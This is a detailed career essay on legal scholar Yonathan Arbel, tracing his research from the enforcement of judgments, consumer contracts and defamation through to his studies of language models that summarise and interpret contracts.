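# Yonathan Arbel: a career from law and economics to the law of artificial intelligence

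## Education and early career, to 2017

Yonathan Arbel is a legal scholar who writes on contracts, defamation and the law of artificial intelligence. He joined the University of Alabama in 2017, and the University of Miami welcomed him to its law faculty in September 2026. He came to AI from the study of debts, promises and court judgments, and from a long-standing concern with how often people don't receive what courts award them.

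Most of his early work is in private law, which governs dealings between private parties and chiefly covers contracts, property and torts (wrongs, such as negligence, for which the wrongdoer owes compensation). His method comes largely from law and economics, which studies the incentives that legal rules create and the costs and benefits that follow. For example, an economist of law asks how much care surgeons will take in future if courts make them pay for a certain kind of mistake, rather than whether one surgeon was negligent in a past operation.

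### Jerusalem and Stanford

Arbel studied law and the humanities together at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and graduated summa cum laude in 2008. Arbel's curriculum vitae (2025) lists work alongside the degree, including a post in an anti-corruption unit under Israel's Minister of the Interior and a research fellowship at the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank in Jerusalem, both from 2005 to 2007. The institute later published *Information Wants to Be Free* (2010), a 232-page policy paper by Arbel and Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler on Israel's Freedom of Information Act. The paper covers the theory and the doctrine, how the authorities applied the Act, and the difficulties they had in doing so.

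In 2007 he was a research assistant to Aharon Barak, the retired president of Israel's Supreme Court and the judge most closely associated with purposive interpretation, the practice of reading laws and contracts in light of their aims. He then clerked at the court for Justice Ayala Procaccia. In 2009 he completed a JSM, a research master's degree in law, at Stanford. There he trained in socio-legal research, the study of law through the people who use it, and he relied on that training for his first substantial article.

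Around this time Arbel co-founded Lexidale, a consultancy that advised EU institutions and national governments on legal policy. Its projects included a study for the European Commission on the directive that allows companies from different member states to merge. The Maltese law firm GANADO, which contributed to the study, dates it to September 2013 and names Thomas Biermeyer of Lexidale as its author. Arbel's own entry for the study dates it to 2012 and lists Arbel as project leader.

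The firm's dates are also unclear. According to Arbel's curriculum vitae, he ran Lexidale from 2009 until a "successful exit" in 2015. A 2025 profile from the University of Alabama School of Law puts the founding in 2010 and the sale of his stake in 2017. He may have stopped managing the firm before he sold his share, though the Alabama profile describes him as managing partner until the sale.

### Harvard and the question of enforcement

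Arbel received an SJD (Doctor of Juridical Science), the research doctorate for people who already hold law degrees, from Harvard Law School in 2015. During these years he also taught the economics of contract law to undergraduates in Harvard's economics department, led a workshop on debt and default, and spent a year as a clinical fellow with a project on predatory student lending.

Arbel's dissertation was called *The Execution and Enforcement of Private Legal Obligations*. Law students learn much less about what happens after someone wins a judgment, or after a promise falls due and is not kept, than about who ought to win a case. In *Private Law and Asset Shielding*, a post for Harvard's New Private Law Blog, Arbel (2016) complained of "a real gap" in what scholars know about the work of sheriffs and bailiffs and about the private arrangements that do the same job.

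The gap matters because enforcement changes what a legal right is worth. Since a 1979 article by Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser, scholars have described people as bargaining "in the shadow of the law", meaning that each side settles for roughly what it expects a court to award. In *Specific Performance in Action*, another post for the blog, Arbel argues that people in fact bargain in "the shadow of the sheriff". If the winner of a $10,000 judgment has a 40% chance of collecting it, at a cost of $1,000, the judgment is worth about $3,000 to her, and a sensible opponent will offer something closer to $3,000 than to $10,000.

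The committee included two leading economists of law and one of their best-known critics. Steven Shavell built mathematical models of accident law in which liability gives people a financial reason to be careful. In a 1986 article close to Arbel's subject, he examined the "judgment-proof" injurer, who owns less than the harm he might cause and therefore has too little reason to be careful. Louis Kaplow wrote *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) with Shavell. They argue that policymakers should judge legal rules only by their effects on people's well-being and give fairness no independent weight.

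Duncan Kennedy, the third member, helped found critical legal studies, a movement that treats legal doctrine as a field of political conflict. He has argued that private law contains opposing individualist and altruist ideals, and that economists' talk of efficiency hides choices about who should get what. A student of enforcement could learn from all three members. Liability that nobody collects does little to deter carelessness, and if some people can use the collection process better than others, rights that are equal on paper are unequal in practice.

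### What plaintiffs do with a right to performance

Suppose a carpenter agrees to sell a table for $100 to a buyer who values it at $150, and a second customer then offers $180. If the carpenter breaks the first contract, a court can award expectation damages, which make the buyer as well off as if the carpenter had kept the contract. If she has not yet paid, she would receive $50. The court can instead order specific performance, which requires the carpenter to hand over the table.

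Economists often defend damages by arguing that the carpenter will then break the promise only when someone else values the table more. If another buyer offers $180, he can pay the $50 in damages and still end up $30 better off. Some add that an order to perform does little harm either, since the original buyer can sell him her right to the table for between $50 and $80. Theorists who start from rights and duties mostly prefer specific performance, because they think the carpenter owes the buyer the table he promised.

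Both sides of the debate over specific performance tend to assume that a plaintiff who wins the order will get either the promised performance or a good price for giving it up. In *Contract Remedies in Action*, Arbel (2015) examined whether this happens in Israel. American courts order specific performance only in exceptional cases, chiefly those involving land and unique goods. Israel followed the same common-law rule until 1970, when a new statute transformed its law of remedies (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). Specific performance is now the default there, but the rest of Israeli contract law is still similar enough to American law to allow comparison.

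Arbel interviewed eighteen people: six litigants, eleven lawyers and a magistrate judge. He found them through cases in a commercial database and chose them for "maximum variation", so that they would differ as much as possible. A sample of this kind can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is.

Arbel found that many plaintiffs do not want specific performance, the remedy that theorists think best for them. They sought it in well under a third of the litigated cases he sampled. Later research on Israeli judgments from 1948 to 2016 is consistent with this, since use of the remedy fell after the reform of 1970. The interviews suggested several reasons. An order to perform is harder to execute than a money judgment, and by the time a court rules, the plaintiff may no longer want the thing or may not want to deal with the defendant. Some lawyers also steer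 clients away from the remedy, because a lawyer on a contingency fee can take a share of damages but not a share of a repaired roof.

Plaintiffs who did ask for specific performance sometimes had aims other than performance itself. The request could persuade a judge that the plaintiff was sincere, and it spared both sides the expense of proving monetary losses. A few plaintiffs wanted the order as leverage in negotiations. But the parties often failed to strike the bargain that economists expect after judgment, because they had come to distrust each other or because individual plaintiffs disliked putting a price on what they had won. Lawyers for large firms reported no such reluctance among their clients.

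One plaintiff ordered a custom-made door for her new home, and the company delivered one that opened the wrong way. She sued and won an order for specific performance. When Arbel visited a few years later, the door opened the right way, and she told him enforcement had been quick. No court officer had supervised the work. Arbel calls this enforcement by "validation." The judge only has to compare the finished product with a known standard, which costs far less than monitoring the job.

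On this basis he criticizes American courts for reserving specific performance for unique goods. A unique good has no standard to check it against, so he argues that the law offers the remedy where it is hardest to enforce. The criticism is strong for goods not yet made, such as a commissioned portrait, but much weaker for an existing painting or a plot of land, where the court orders a transfer and has little quality to judge.

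Caprice Roberts reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new scholarship. She thought it put the theoretical debate in context but left open whether it would end the stalemate between the two schools or prompt studies with larger samples. She also pointed out a tension in Arbel's proposals, which would let plaintiffs choose between performance and damages even though he doubts that they choose well and wants judges to keep wide discretion over the remedy.

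### Why debtors do not hide more

A money judgment is easier to execute only if the creditor can get at the loser's money. Arbel (2016), in *Shielding of Assets and Lending Contracts*, studied when a debtor will put assets out of a creditor's reach, for instance by moving them to an offshore trust or making a sham transfer to a relative. Prosecutors rarely pursue people who do this, so economists find it puzzling that debtors don't do it more often.

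Part of the answer is the recourse principle, the ordinary rule that a lender may collect from anything the borrower owns. Arbel gives the example of a borrower who owes $10,000 and has $10,000 in collateral and $15,000 in other assets. If the lender could take only the collateral, the borrower could spend $8,000 on moving it offshore and come out $2,000 ahead. Under the recourse principle, the same move gains her nothing, because the lender can collect from her other assets. She would have to hide more than $15,000 before the lender lost anything, and hide all $25,000 to escape the debt entirely.

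Now let hiding cost 80 cents for every dollar hidden, the rate implied by that example, and compare two borrowers who each owe $10,000:

| Borrower's total assets | Cost of hiding everything | Debt escaped | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | gain of $2,000 |
| $25,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | loss of $10,000 |

At this rate, a borrower gains from hiding assets only if they own less than $12,500. So for a given debt, richer borrowers are less likely to cheat.

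A lender who expects a poor borrower to hide her assets will be less willing to lend to her, even if she means to repay. Promising not to hide them does not help, because breaking the promise would only add another debt that nobody can collect. Arbel therefore suggests that public spending on enforcement might be a way to fight poverty traps. A lender can also have reason to forgive part of a debt. For example, a borrower with $12,000 can escape a debt of $10,000 by spending $9,600. If the lender cuts the claim to $9,500, paying it costs her less than escaping it.

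All of this assumes that hiding more money costs more. If an offshore trust charged a flat fee of $8,000, protecting $25,000 would cost the same as protecting $10,000, and greater wealth would no longer discourage anyone from hiding it. Arbel thinks that larger sums ordinarily cost more to hide, which is plausible, but facts about the trade are scarce. *In Trust We Trust*, which Arbel wrote after the Panama Papers leak, reports estimates of the money held offshore that range from one to five trillion dollars.

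(Alabama's online repository catalogues the article under Arbel and Considine (2016), whereas the journal listing and the curriculum vitae name Arbel alone. He held a Considine fellowship at Harvard, which probably explains the second name.)

### Apologies, and the move to Alabama

Arbel stayed at Harvard for a year after his doctorate as a postdoctoral fellow in private law, and was managing editor of the New Private Law Blog. He spent 2016–17 as a visiting assistant professor at Villanova University, where he taught contracts. In his next article, written with Yotam Kaplan, then a private law fellow at Harvard, he extended his interest in incentives to torts.

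Thirty-six American states had passed "apology laws", most of which stop a plaintiff from using an apology as evidence of fault. The standard example is a surgeon who wants to apologise but fears the apology will be used in court. In *Tort Reform Through the Back Door*, Arbel and Kaplan (2017) argue that for hospitals, insurers and other large organisations these laws work much like a cap on damages. An apology costs such an organisation little, and victims who receive one often drop their claims or settle for less. A hospital that expects to pay less for its mistakes has less reason to spend money preventing them.

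For the size of the effect, Arbel and Kaplan cite research on hospitals by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu, and report a reduction in payments of $32,000 to $73,000 per case. They note in a footnote that the largest reductions came in severe cases, while payments in minor ones may have risen slightly. These figures don't measure whether hospitals became less safe, which Arbel and Kaplan acknowledge still needs much empirical work.

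Alabama hired Arbel in 2017 and introduced him as an expert on "the enforcement of contracts and commercial obligations" in an announcement carried by the Association of American Law Schools.

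## Contracts, consumers and defamation: the first work at Alabama

Arbel started at Alabama as an assistant professor. He became an associate professor in 2020 and Rose Professor of Law in 2024. According to his curriculum vitae, he has taught contracts, sales, secured transactions (loans backed by collateral), contract theory, defamation, and a course on AI and the law.

Most of his articles from these years concern consumer markets or defamation. In both fields he studied legal rules that rely on ordinary people to do things such as answer a lawsuit, read a contract, write an honest review or judge whether a rumour is true.

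### Debts that nobody disputes

When a company sues a consumer over an unpaid credit card bill and the consumer doesn't respond, the court usually enters a default judgment, and the company wins without proving its claim. American courts enter millions of these judgments every year. In *Adminization*, Arbel (2018) argued that having so few people defend themselves encourages baseless claims. He cited a study that found no evidence of the debt in 46% of collection cases. He also described "sewer service", in which a collector falsely claims to have delivered the summons.

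People sued for debt often act rationally when they ignore the lawsuit. Arbel estimates that a lawyer costs $800 to $1,600 in an average case, about as much as the case is worth. Many reformers want the government to pay for the lawyer. Arbel took the $897 per case that a New York legal aid fund reported, multiplied it by the roughly 32 million Americans who would qualify, and arrived at $28.7 billion a year. This estimate assumes one case per person per year and covers every kind of civil dispute, so it probably overstates the cost of helping only people sued for debt. Arbel doubts that limiting the aid to them would save much, and he expects creditors to respond by spending more on their own lawyers.

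He would instead have an agency check claims whether or not the consumer turns up. Creditors would first send basic details of each debt to a regulator such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Software would reject claims with obvious defects, such as debts too old to enforce. Auditors would investigate a sample of the rest, demand proof, and fine companies that had filed baseless claims. The agency itself would also send the consumer a plain form with boxes to tick for admitting or contesting the debt.

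Auditing a small sample of claims can be enough to deter abuse if the fines are large. Suppose a collector files baseless claims for $1,000 each, all of which would succeed by default, and the agency audits one in fifty. For every fifty claims, the collector wins $49,000 and pays one fine, so any fine above $49,000 makes the practice unprofitable. But a debt buyer with few assets can close down before paying the fine, which is Shavell's "judgment-proof" problem again.

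Arbel proposed starting with random samples and later using machine learning to pick out suspicious cases, as card companies already do with fraud. He expected court records to supply the training data. That seems optimistic, because a default judgment shows only that the consumer didn't answer, not whether the debt was real. Audits would produce better data. The plan also needs a willing regulator, and Arbel (2019) wrote in *Reputation Failure* that the Trump administration had "effectively defanged" the bureau.

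*Payday* (2020) treats unpaid wages as a debt employers owe their workers, though workers rarely think of them that way. Someone who earns $100 a day and gets paid every ten working days has in effect lent her employer $500 without interest after five days. If a bill arrives that day, she may have to borrow at a high rate although she has already earned the money. Arbel argues for much more frequent pay, which modern payment technology makes cheap. The article won the American College of Consumer Financial Services' writing competition in 2021.

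### Reviews, reputation and the nudnik

Many scholars hope that online reviews will make some consumer regulation unnecessary, since a seller who cheats will lose future customers. In *Reputation Failure*, Arbel objects that these scholars rarely ask who writes the reviews. A review is a public good that every later shopper can use, but the person who took the time to write it usually earns nothing. People therefore write for private reasons, such as anger, gratitude or payment, and those who write are not typical customers.

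This distorts reviews in several ways. Reviews accumulate slowly because few buyers write them, and those who do tend to be delighted or furious. Some reviewers also don't write what they think. When eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other, for example, buyers left good ratings partly because they feared bad ones in return.

Suppose 100 people buy a toaster. Ten love it, ten hate it and eighty find it acceptable. If half of those with strong feelings post a review, but only one in twenty of the others does, the toaster gets five glowing reviews, five angry ones and four lukewarm ones. Shoppers would mistake a dull but dependable toaster for a gamble. More reviews would not correct the mistake, because the next 100 buyers would add the same mix.

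Amazon's ratings do cluster at the extremes. Arbel also cites Bart de Langhe and colleagues, who compared online ratings with scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The average correlation was only 0.18, and about a third of the correlations were negative. These figures don't prove that reviews mislead, because experts and buyers may value different things. Laboratory studies offer stronger evidence, since the ratings follow a very different pattern when researchers ask people to rate products, including people who would not have posted a review on their own.

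Arbel concedes that not every failure of reputation is severe and that experienced shoppers can correct for some of the bias. Where reputation fails, he favours stricter rules on safety and quality, but he also wants the law to improve reviews. His proposals include accrediting review platforms, policing fake reviews and lowering the legal risk of honest criticism, since some businesses sue customers over bad reviews.

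A few consumers complain even when the effort outweighs anything they can hope to recover. In *Theory of the Nudnik*, Arbel and Shapira (2020) call them nudniks, from the Yiddish word for a pest or nag. Most people won't spend hours fighting a $4 overcharge, but a nudnik will, because she gets satisfaction from pursuing the grievance. Roy Shapira studies how law and corporate reputation affect each other, and he shared Arbel's interest in market discipline.

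An older theory held that a minority of careful readers keeps contracts fair for everyone, because sellers can't tell who reads the terms. But in many markets almost nobody reads them. Arbel and Shapira think even one nudnik may be enough, if her complaint reaches a regulator, a journalist, a court or other shoppers.

But Arbel and Shapira describe how sellers can increasingly use customer data to predict who is likely to complain and how far the complaint would spread. A seller can then refuse to deal with that customer or buy her silence. Suppose a firm overcharges 100,000 customers by $4 each and expects 50 of them to complain. If it refunds those 50 and gives each a $100 credit, it spends $5,200 and keeps $394,800. The nudniks are satisfied, and nobody else learns of the overcharge.

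Arbel and Shapira proposed stopping sellers from blocking the publication of complaints, speeding up official investigations and letting more consumers sue. Meirav Furth-Matzkin, a law professor at UCLA, accepted much of the theory but asked who gains from this activism. *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism* (Furth-Matzkin 2021) cites surveys in which people who complain are typically younger, better educated and richer than those who don't. If firms pay off complainers, poorer customers may subsidise richer ones. Better-off shoppers may also be more likely to see the complaints that nudniks publish, and firms may change their products to suit nudniks rather than customers in general.

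The surveys cover ordinary complainers, a much larger group than nudniks, and one of the main surveys dates from 1975. Even so, the objection about payoffs is persuasive, because it depends on the same targeting that worries Arbel and Shapira. It is less persuasive for complaints that become public and lead a firm to refund everyone.

### Do capital letters work?

Contract law also requires companies to make certain terms conspicuous, so that consumers are warned before anything goes wrong. For instance, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute behind most American sales law, requires this of clauses that remove basic warranties. Companies usually comply by printing the clause in capital letters, and American courts have accepted the practice since at least 1899.

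Arbel tested it with Andrew Toler, a 2020 graduate of the University of Alabama School of Law. For *ALL-CAPS* (2020), they first collected the standard contracts of 500 large companies, including Amazon and Uber. About 77% of the contracts contained at least one paragraph entirely in capitals.

They then ran experiments with about 570 participants. In the main one, people read a contract whose cancellation policy for a free trial was in either capitals or ordinary type, then answered questions about the policy. Capitals did not improve recall. They seemed to do harm among readers over 55, where 60% of those who saw capitals gave wrong answers, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary type.

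In further tests, Arbel and Toler found no advantage to capitals under tighter time limits. Readers rated contracts in capitals 22% harder to read and 13% harder to understand. In an exploratory comparison, 27% of readers who saw bold type got one question wrong, compared with 48% to 57% of those who saw plain, capitalised or boxed text.

The result for older readers comes from only part of the sample, and the published abstract reports only "some evidence" of harm. The finding that capitals don't help is more secure, since a larger study reached the same conclusion. Romano, Rose and Sotis (2024), in *Colors Can Help Consumers Understand Contracts*, offered 4,000 people a choice of prize, $20 in cash or a $25 Amazon gift card, and showed them the card's terms. Capitals did not help them understand the clause limiting Amazon's liability, but yellow highlighting did. The related article *Color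 Helps Consumers Notice and Understand Contract Terms*, however, reports that colour works less well when multiple clauses are involved.

Arbel and Toler want courts to stop treating capital letters as proof of consent. A company that relied on a harsh term would instead have to show that it had made the term noticeable. Nancy Kim, who reviewed a draft for Jotwell, found the case against capitals strong but thought it unclear how this proposal differed from earlier ones that also shift the burden of proof to companies. Changing the typeface also doesn't help consumers who never open the contract. Arbel later approached that problem through software that reads contracts for them.

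### Defamation and its audiences

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials have had to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth to win a defamation case about their official conduct. By 2019, President Trump and Justice Clarence Thomas had both called for changes that would make such cases easier to win. People debating the issue usually weigh the victim's reputation against the speaker's freedom.

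In *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Laws* (2019), Arbel and Murat Mungan, an economist of law, considered how listeners respond to defamation law. If the law increases the penalties for lying, people will tell fewer damaging lies. Listeners who know this will think a damaging story more likely to be true and act on it more readily. People who are still lied about will then be worse off than under a weaker law. Arbel wrote elsewhere that defamation law "might exacerbate the harmful effect of lies".

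In a hypothetical example, fifty job applicants have stolen from a previous employer, and former colleagues truthfully report them. Other applicants face false reports of theft. The new employer can't tell the true reports from the false ones, and will reject the reported applicants only if at least two-thirds of the reports are true.

| Liability for false reports | True reports | False reports | Share that is true | What the employer does | Innocent applicants rejected |
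|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 50 | 50% | Ignores the reports | 0 |
| Stricter | 50 | 20 | 71% | Rejects everyone named | 20 |
| Very strict | 50 | 5 | 91% | Rejects everyone named | 5 |

Moving from weak to stricter liability prevents thirty lies, but twenty innocent people are turned down for jobs they would otherwise have got. The employer gains because he now avoids fifty thieves. The rejected applicants could sue whoever lied about them, but that helps only if they can find the speaker and collect the money.

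This result depends on the employer's cut-off. If harm instead rose in proportion to belief, fifty lies that people half believed would do as much damage as 25 that they fully believed, while twenty lies believed at 71% would do as much as about 14. Each remaining victim would suffer more, but total harm would fall. The example also assumes that stricter law doesn't deter true reports. If fear of a lawsuit silenced thirty of the fifty truthful colleagues, only half of the remaining forty reports would be true, and the employer would go back to ignoring them. So the argument shows only that stricter law can backfire.

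Arbel and Mungan developed the idea into a formal model in *Defamation Law & Bayesian Audiences* (2023), assuming that listeners update their beliefs by the rules of probability. In *The Credibility Effect* (2023), Arbel tested the underlying assumption in experiments and found that people give damaging statements more credence when they think defamation law is stricter. Whether total harm rises also depends on how people act on their beliefs and whether they know anything about defamation law outside an experiment.

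*A Status Theory of Defamation Law* (2024) is about what the law protects, and connects reputation with social status. A story can lower a person's status even when no employer or customer acts on it, so counting lost jobs would miss part of the harm.

In *Truth Bounties* (2024), Arbel and Michael Gilbert, a law professor at the University of Virginia, also proposed a way to make true statements more credible without stricter liability. Publishers would voluntarily pledge money on a story's accuracy, and anyone who proved the story false to a panel of private arbitrators would collect the pledge. Readers could see whether anyone had challenged the story.

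Suppose a newspaper pledges $10,000 and challengers catch every error. If the story has a 5% chance of being false, the pledge costs the paper $500 on average. If the chance is 80%, it costs $8,000. Careful publishers can therefore afford pledges that careless ones can't. Unlike defamation law, a bounty could also cover falsehoods that damage nobody's reputation, such as an invented medical cure. But a wealthy propagandist might treat the occasional $10,000 loss as an advertising expense, especially if more people read the story than learn it was false.

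## Language models as readers of contracts and guides to legal standards

Arbel came to language models through the old contract-law problem that consumers rarely read what they sign. Shoppers who don't know the terms can't reward sellers for offering better ones, so sellers have little reason to offer them. Lawmakers have mostly tried to make contracts easier to read by requiring plain language or conspicuous type like the kind Arbel had tested in *ALL-CAPS*.

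### Software that reads for the consumer

In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), Arbel and Shmuel Becher, a consumer law scholar at Victoria University of Wellington, suggested letting software read contracts for people. Their "smart readers" would run on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text how to read, summarise and write. They could explain a clause in simple words, adapt the explanation to the person asking, and score the contract against a competitor's. Someone choosing between two gyms could learn in seconds that one charges $200 for leaving early.

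The software might get a term wrong, and companies might write contracts to mislead it. Changes in wording that a person would hardly notice can alter a model's output. A gym that knew which program its customers used could keep rewording its $200 clause until the program's summary left it out.

Arbel (2024), in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, tested how well language models from about 2023 could shorten and simplify the contracts of companies such as Netflix and Google. On average, they cut a contract to about 30% of its length and its estimated reading time from almost 21 minutes to about six. The language itself improved much less, becoming easier by only about one and a half school grades on a common readability test. The best model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, brought contracts down to a fifth-grade level, while some models made them harder to read. The number of difficult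 words fell by 61%, but the text shrank by more, so difficult words probably made up a larger share of the shortened contracts.

Arbel also checked individual clauses that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had simplified. Netflix's terms ruled out refunds only as far as the law allowed, but in GPT-4's version, Netflix cannot give refunds. A customer whose local law guarantees a refund might so never ask for one. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s arbitration clause, GPT-4 left out the subscriber's right to complain to government agencies. Its version of an Amazon clause made clear that goods belong to the buyer once the carrier has them, but not that the buyer bears the loss if the parcel then disappears. Consumers who relied on these versions would underestimate their rights or risks.

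Arbel concluded that smart readers can't replace lawyers but are good enough for many everyday transactions. That seems fair if the alternative is not reading the contract at all. But he judged the quality of the summaries himself, and the other measures describe the text rather than what consumers understood.

The readability tests also have problems, since they mostly count long sentences and unusual words. "Time is of the essence" scores as easy English, but few people outside the law know that it can let one side cancel the contract if the other is late. In *The Readability of Contracts* (2024), Arbel applied such tests to two million agreements and found that the median consumer contract scores about the same as a daily news article. If so, laws that require a certain score may change little. People who read the news easily may be skipping contracts because of their length or because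 they see nothing to gain from reading them.

### Generative interpretation

In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2023) proposed that judges use language models to help settle disputes over what a contract means. The *New York University Law Review* published the final version in 2024. David Hoffman teaches contract law at the University of Pennsylvania. He and Arbel start from the aim, shared by most courts, of working out what the parties would have said the disputed words meant if someone had asked them when they made the contract.

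Courts disagree about which evidence to use when interpreting a contract. Textualists, who prevail in New York, rely on the ordinary meaning of the written words. Contextualists, whose best-known rulings come from California in the 1960s, also admit outside evidence such as emails, earlier drafts and the customs of a trade. Suppose a florist promises a hotel "fresh flowers every week", and their emails show that both expected a break in August, when the hotel closes. A contextualist would consider the emails, while a strict textualist would require the florist to deliver in August too.

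Textualism is cheaper and makes it harder for a party to a failed deal to invent a favorable account of what was agreed. But judges can be too sure of what words plainly mean. In an experiment that Arbel and Hoffman cite, judges overestimated how many other people, including other judges, would read a contract as they did. Textualism can also take a lot of work. After Hurricane Katrina, a federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises before deciding that "flood" in an insurance policy includes water from failed levees.

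Arbel and Hoffman think a language model can give judges a cheaper check on their intuitions. Developers train these models to predict the next word in a text, and a mechanism called attention adjusts the weight of each word based on the words around it. In an insurance policy, for instance, the model treats "premium" as a payment rather than a mark of quality.

One of their case studies is the divorce of Jennie and Mark Famiglio. Clause 5.3a of the couple's prenuptial agreement required Mark to pay Jennie an amount that rose with the number of full years they had been married "at the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". Jennie filed for divorce after seven years but never served the papers and later dropped the case. She filed again after ten years. Mark owed $2.7 million if the first petition counted and $4.2 million if the second did.

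A Florida appeals court ruled for Mark in 2019, reasoning that "a" petition ordinarily means the first one. The court explained that if a golf course tells players to stop when a thunderstorm approaches, everyone understands this to mean the first storm.

Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was already being replaced by GPT-4. They asked which filing sets the number of years if one spouse files a petition, withdraws it and files a new one a few years later. The model answered that the second filing does, which favoured Jennie. They then looked up the probabilities the model had given to the word after its opening "The", which were 94.72% for "second", 4.44% for "date" and 0.68% for "first".

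The 94.72% is the probability of the next word, not the probability that Jennie was right. Arbel and Hoffman note that a sentence beginning "The first filing" could still have ended "would not control". For this case they report only one wording of the question, and nobody has independent evidence of what the couple intended. The model gave the opposite answer to the court's, so it wasn't repeating the published opinion.

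They tested the wording more thoroughly in a dispute over Duke Ellington's royalties. In 1961 Ellington agreed to split foreign revenue equally with his music publisher after outside companies took their fees. The publisher, by then part of EMI, later used its own foreign affiliates and let them take fees first. If an affiliate keeps $50 of every $100, the Ellington estate receives $25 instead of $50. The contract also bound the publisher's "other affiliates", and New York's highest court held that this unambiguously meant affiliates that existed in 1961.

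Arbel and Hoffman asked each of four models twenty versions of the question at ten settings of "temperature", which controls how random the output is. Most answers included affiliates created later, though the share varied by model. Arbel and Hoffman treat this as a warning against the court's confidence rather than proof that the court was wrong.

The method can also include evidence from outside the contract. In *Stewart v. Newbury*, a contractor stopped building a foundry because the owner wouldn't pay him monthly. Their letters didn't cover when payment was due. The contractor said they had agreed by telephone on payment "in the usual manner", and that builders usually received 85% of what they were owed each month. Arbel and Hoffman told two models to assume that payment normally falls due when the work is substantially finished. They then added the evidence one piece at a time and recorded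 each model's stated confidence that the owner had to pay monthly.

| Evidence supplied | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters alone | 10% | 10% |
| Letters and phone call | 75% | 20% |
| Letters, phone call and industry custom | 95% | 90% |

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that a judge could use such figures to decide which evidence to hear. They also warn that only the direction of each change is reliable, which limits the suggestion because the decision depends on how much a piece of evidence matters. The phone call could decide the case according to GPT-4's figures but barely matters according to Claude 2's.

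Arbel and Hoffman don't want models to replace judges, and they describe several dangers. A lawyer can phrase a question to get the answer she wants. Models favour the majority's use of language, which may differ from that of the people who signed the contract. Models also learn from text written after the contract. For example, writing about Hurricane Katrina may have tied "levee" to "flood" more closely than homeowners did when they bought their policies. Arbel and Hoffman therefore advise judges to disclose the model and prompts they use, and to compare results from several models and prompts.

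### Judges and critics

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, tried something similar in 2024 in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a case about whether a landscaper's insurance covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether it includes such a job, and their answers suggested that it could. The court decided the case on another ground, but in a separate opinion Newsom urged judges to consider whether language models might help them interpret texts. Later, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked models about "physically restrained", a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines. Newsom wanted to know how the public uses a phrase, which is a narrower question than what two particular parties intended.

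Miller (2025) notes in *Extraordinary Meaning* that reactions to the two opinions ranged from enthusiasm to scepticism. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) are among the sceptics. They argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the way companies design chatbots can encourage lawyers and judges to misuse them, by accident or on purpose. They still accept the use of language models alongside other interpretive tools, and they offer guidance for doing so.

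Several researchers have tested how stable the models' answers are. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, found that slight changes in the format of a question can produce "wildly different conclusions". They also found at best a moderate correlation between the models' answers and those people gave to similar questions. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the law professor Jonathan Choi similarly argued that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and how researchers process the output.

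Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi's own figures are less alarming. Choi reworded the questions in five legal scenarios about 2,000 times each. By Arbel and Hoffman's calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of the rewordings in two scenarios, 2% to 9% in a third, and between 28% and 52% in the other two. They note that Choi took all five scenarios from hotly contested appeals. However, judges have the most reason to consult a model in such cases.

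They also argue that people disagree at least as much as models do. When Choi asked about ordinary meaning, for example whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer. The three models he tested were 20 to 24 points away. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that one judge's intuition is more reliable than a model's answer. It is less persuasive if the model is meant to replace a survey, because the average of a hundred people's answers is a much better guide to public opinion than one person's. On these figures, a model does about as well as one person.

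Arbel and Hoffman would rely on opposing lawyers to counter loaded prompts. Each side would disclose its model, prompt and settings, and the other side could run its own query. Parties could also name a model in the contract, in what Arbel and Hoffman call a "choice of model" clause. Neither side could then search for a favourable model after a dispute arose, and both could check in advance how the model fills gaps in the contract. In a consumer contract, though, the company would choose the model, and few customers would notice the clause.

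### Hiding clauses to test the method

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Sobel, Grimmelmann and Stein (2026) argue that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. One of their objections is that no experiment can show whether a model's reading is correct, because there is no accessible record of the right answer. In the Famiglio case, for instance, neither Arbel and Hoffman nor a critic can prove whether the model was right.

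*Generative Gap Filling* is largely an answer to this objection. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a clause, asked readers to predict its content from the rest, and checked the predictions against the hidden clause. Their main experiment used three contracts from court filings: a rapper's tour agreement, an injured worker's agreement with a law firm, and a contract to supply bottles to a tea company.

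In the rapper's case, they wrote a scenario in which the artist slips, gets hurt and cancels the show. Readers chose from four answers about whether the booking agency still earned its commission. Under the hidden clause, the agency earned the full commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six AI models. Arbel and Hoffman ran each model twenty times. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

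| Reader | Correct across the three contracts |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | 59% |
| AI models | 88% |
| AI models with only the contract's title | 68% |

The last row matters most for the theory. Arbel and Hoffman argue that when a contract is silent on a point, its other clauses still provide a good deal of evidence. Courts and scholars often assume that the judge then has little to go on except legal defaults and her own sense of policy. But the models scored 68% without seeing the contracts, and the text added another twenty points, so most of their success came from knowing what such deals usually contain.

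The text helped most with the rapper's contract, where the models did little better than chance when they had only the title. However, another clause in that contract already preserved the agency's commission after a cancellation without stating the amount, so a careful reader had only part of the answer left to work out.

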